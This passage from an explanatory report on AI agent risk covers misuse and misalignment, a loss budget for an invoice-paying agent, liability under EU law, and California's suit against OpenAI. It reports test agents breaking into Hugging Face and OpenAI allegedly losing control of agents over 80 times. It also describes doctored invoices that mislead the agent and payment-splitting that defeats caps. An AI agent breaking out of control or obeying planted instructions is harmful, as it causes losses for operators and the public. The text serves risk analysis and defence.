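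Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, where a system's goals match people's current goals, from dynamic alignment, where the system keeps up as those goals change. Dynamic alignment makes long harmful plans easier because the system keeps following the planner. A statically aligned system may stop serving a malicious planner whose goals change, but it may also stop serving honest users for the same reason. If the wholesaler changes its payment policy, it needs the agent to follow the new policy at once, and a thief who gives the agent a new instruction needs the same flexibility.

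The conflict is only partial, since developers also train models to refuse harmful requests. But people with access to a model's weights can undo that training cheaply. Corrigibility, meaning people's ability to correct a system's goals, has a similar weakness because a malicious person could change the goals too.

A more competent agent makes fewer mistakes but is also more useful to a malicious user. The added risk matters less to the wholesaler than to a model developer. An agent needs little skill to pay one account, so a better model barely increases what a clerk can steal. A developer serves many users it knows little about, and some of them may want help with attacks that a weaker model couldn't complete.

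Some measures create less conflict between reducing misuse and reducing misalignment. Robustness research aims to keep a model's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile input without making the model more obedient, though a very robust model with badly chosen goals could be hard to redirect. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more confident about outside risk assessments, customer identity checks and clear liability for harm, since these can reduce either problem without obviously increasing the other.

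### A budget for the invoice agent

The wholesaler can compare remedies by estimating how much each would save. The monthly figures below are invented. In the last column, harness limits stop any single event from costing more than $2,000.

| Source | Events | Loss per event | Monthly loss | Loss with attack success halved | Loss with a $2,000 cap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Design flaws | 20 | $500 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
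| Attacks | 0.6 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 | $1,200 |
| Misalignment | 1 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Malicious use | 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
| Total | | | $35,000 | $29,000 | $15,200 |

Halving the attack success rate saves $6,000, while the cap saves $19,800. Attacks are the largest single source of loss, but the cap saves more because it also reduces losses from misalignment and malicious use. The cap works whether or not the wholesaler identifies what caused an event.

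In general, if source *s* causes λₛ events a month and each loses an amount *L*ₛ, the expected monthly loss under a cap *c* is

Σ λₛ E[min(*L*ₛ, *c*)]

Here E means the average, and min(*L*ₛ, *c*) is the smaller of the loss and the cap. The table treats every loss as equal to the average for its source. If losses vary, the cap saves at least as much as the table shows. For example, the 20 design flaws might cause 19 losses of $100 and one of $8,100. The average loss would still be $500, but the cap would save $6,100 instead of nothing.

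The savings from different remedies usually can't be added together. Once the cap is in place, halving attack success saves only $600 a month, because each successful attack costs $2,000 instead of $20,000. Design flaws account for about two-thirds of the remaining loss, and halving their number would save $5,000. The wholesaler should therefore spend next on clearer rules and better register entries.

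The cost of each remedy also matters. The harness could hold payments above $2,000 for a second employee to check. If 300 of the held invoices each month are honest and each check costs $10 in staff time, checking them costs $3,000 a month. The cap still saves $16,800 overall, although some suppliers will wait longer for their money.

### When average losses mislead

The budget assumes that attackers behave the same way after the wholesaler changes its defences. Suppose the 0.6 successful attacks a month come from 60 fraudulent emails with a 1% success rate. If a new filter cuts the rate to 0.5% but the fraudsters send 120 emails, the wholesaler still has 0.6 successful attacks a month and the $6,000 saving disappears. Repairing an ambiguous rule wouldn't provoke this response, because the suppliers who triggered the flaw weren't trying to exploit it.

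A thief can also adapt to a cap by splitting payments. If the cap applies to each payment separately, a fraudster can still take $20,000 in ten payments of $2,000, and a dishonest clerk can take $8,000 in four. The cap then prevents only $3,000 of losses, all from misalignment. The harness should instead apply the cap to total payments to each payee over a longer period. It should also limit total payments to new accounts, since a fraudster may use several.

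Averages can also hide rare, severe losses. An average of $20,000 per successful attack could mean that 99 out of 100 attacks take $5,000 each and the other takes $1,505,000. At 0.6 successful attacks a month, the wholesaler would experience 100 in about 14 years, so it would have about a 7% chance of suffering a severe one in any one year. Over the long run, these severe attacks would account for about three-quarters of all losses.

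After a typical year, the wholesaler would estimate from its records that attacks cost about $3,000 a month instead of $12,000. It would then rank attacks as the smallest of the four sources when they are actually the largest. A single loss of $1.5 million could also bankrupt the company, while the same total spread over many years might not.

The wholesaler would therefore be safer starting with the largest amount the agent could lose before anyone noticed. If the business couldn't survive that loss, it should reduce the agent's permissions or payment limits, even if it has no record of such a loss. Average savings are more useful for choosing among the remaining remedies, and the wholesaler should recalculate them whenever a defence or an attack changes.

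### Who can make each repair

Several companies supply parts of the agent, and a fault may involve more than one part. Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* that safety and security depend on how models, tools and data interact. A weakness that looks minor in one component can harm a user when other components act on its output. For this reason, they consider the usual severity scores for software vulnerabilities insufficient. The wholesaler's email tool may work as designed when it delivers a doctored invoice, and the payment tool may correctly pay the account number it is given, so testing either tool alone would not reveal the fraud.

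| Party | Repairs it can make | What it usually can't repair |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Retrain or withdraw the model, vet customers, monitor accounts across its service | The wholesaler's rules and permissions |
| Agent builder | Check tool inputs, separate data from instructions, code limits into the harness, keep logs | The model's training or an employee's dishonesty |
| Operator | Clarify rules, restrict access, set payment limits, separate staff duties, choose another model | The model's training or a supplier's code |
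| Tool supplier | Offer narrow access keys, make actions reversible, require confirmation for dangerous ones | What the agent does with its other tools |
| Public authority | Require reports, investigate, prosecute criminals, assign liability | A fault in one company's agent before it causes a loss |

The operator should usually act first because it can often do so the same day. After the doctored invoice, the wholesaler can withdraw the agent's access to the register while the builder rewrites the harness so that only staff can mark accounts as verified. The model's developer can use the failed runs to improve later training. The bank could compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. That might expose the fraudster, but it wouldn't catch a payment to the sister company with the same name.

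Somebody also has to be responsible for each repair after it is in place. If the builder provides payment limits but leaves them switched off, and the operator assumes they are on, neither has made the repair. Their contract could state who sets the limits, who tests them and who must warn the other when the model or a tool changes.

Public authorities can require companies to share information they might prefer to keep private. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. A full notification must follow within 72 hours, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The requirement also covers severe security incidents, but an ambiguous payment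 rule would probably not count as an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, so other operators might never learn of it.

### Product defects and wrongdoing in EU law

The company best placed to repair an agent may have little reason to do so if someone else bears the loss. Product liability can change this by making manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), expressly includes software, and an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026, while earlier products remain under the old rules.

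Member states must implement the directive in national law by December 9. Germany's new rules cover apps and AI systems from that date, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's parliament had no government bill to consider, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

The wholesaler could not recover its missing €40,000 under the directive. Only natural persons have a right to compensation, which covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not professional data or property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive also excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear such losses. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts and other national law, which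 the directive leaves in place.

A consumer could have a stronger claim. Suppose someone buys an agent to organise a home computer, and it deletes the family's photographs. The claimant must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider its design, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use, among other things. The claimant does not have to prove whether the agent misunderstood the request or knowingly ignored a rule, because either failure could make the product defective.

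If a hacker caused the deletion by exploiting a defect, the manufacturer is still liable. Under the directive, a third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the damage. gdpr.blog.hu's *product liability cybersecurity vulnerability as defectiveness of a product* (2024) says the directive's preamble applies this principle to hackers who exploit a cybersecurity vulnerability.

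The claimant still has to show a defect, and prompt injection makes this difficult. A manufacturer could argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete protection from an attack that experts can't fully prevent. The claimant could reply that an agent with a known weakness shouldn't be able to delete photographs without asking. Courts will have to decide which expectation is reasonable. The claimant's argument gives builders a reason to limit the damage an agent can do, even if they can't make the model immune.

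A court may reduce the manufacturer's liability or reject it entirely if the owner was careless, for example by approving the deletion despite a clear warning. If a man maliciously uses an agent to delete his neighbour's photographs, the neighbour can claim against the manufacturer only if the agent was also defective, for example because it lacked a safeguard that the law required. The manufacturer would then be liable alongside the man who misused the agent.

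Several companies can be liable for the same damage. A company that sells an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another firm built it. The developer of a defective model inside the agent can also be liable, unless it proves that the defect came from the agent's design or from the builder's instructions. Neither company can exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. A manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by software updates it controls, or by its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

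The rules on evidence give companies another reason to keep records. If a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to do so. A court must also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but may need the activity logs and replay results to do so.

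### California's suit against OpenAI

Product liability law is less suited to the break-in at Hugging Face, because the agents were under test and most ran on a model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. California instead sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight and misled the public about its safeguards.

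The complaint rejects the description of the AI systems as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It therefore blames OpenAI's decisions, whatever the agents' reasons for breaking in.

California also alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to the complaint as reported by Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. It also seeks restitution, the surrender of profits from any violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so the total penalty could depend heavily on how the court counts violations.

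OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. He also promised to work with the attorney general on industry-wide standards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

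Other labs face the same problem, which is a good argument for common standards. It is a weaker defence of OpenAI's tests, because if every major lab knew that agents could behave this way, the risk may have been easier to foresee. OpenAI's later repairs could reduce the need for a court order, but they don't show whether its earlier safeguards were adequate. The court will have to examine what OpenAI knew before the attack and what it had told the public.

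Florida took a different legal route in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI. The complaint includes two product liability counts, two negligence counts, and claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The suit concerns ChatGPT, which is already in public use, and the court may have to decide whether a chatbot is legally a product.

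European politicians disagree about whether new liability rules should cover harm during development. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, now wants a liability law that covers testing and development, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, opposes more regulation and considers the EU's AI Act a complete set of rules, although parts of it are not yet in force.
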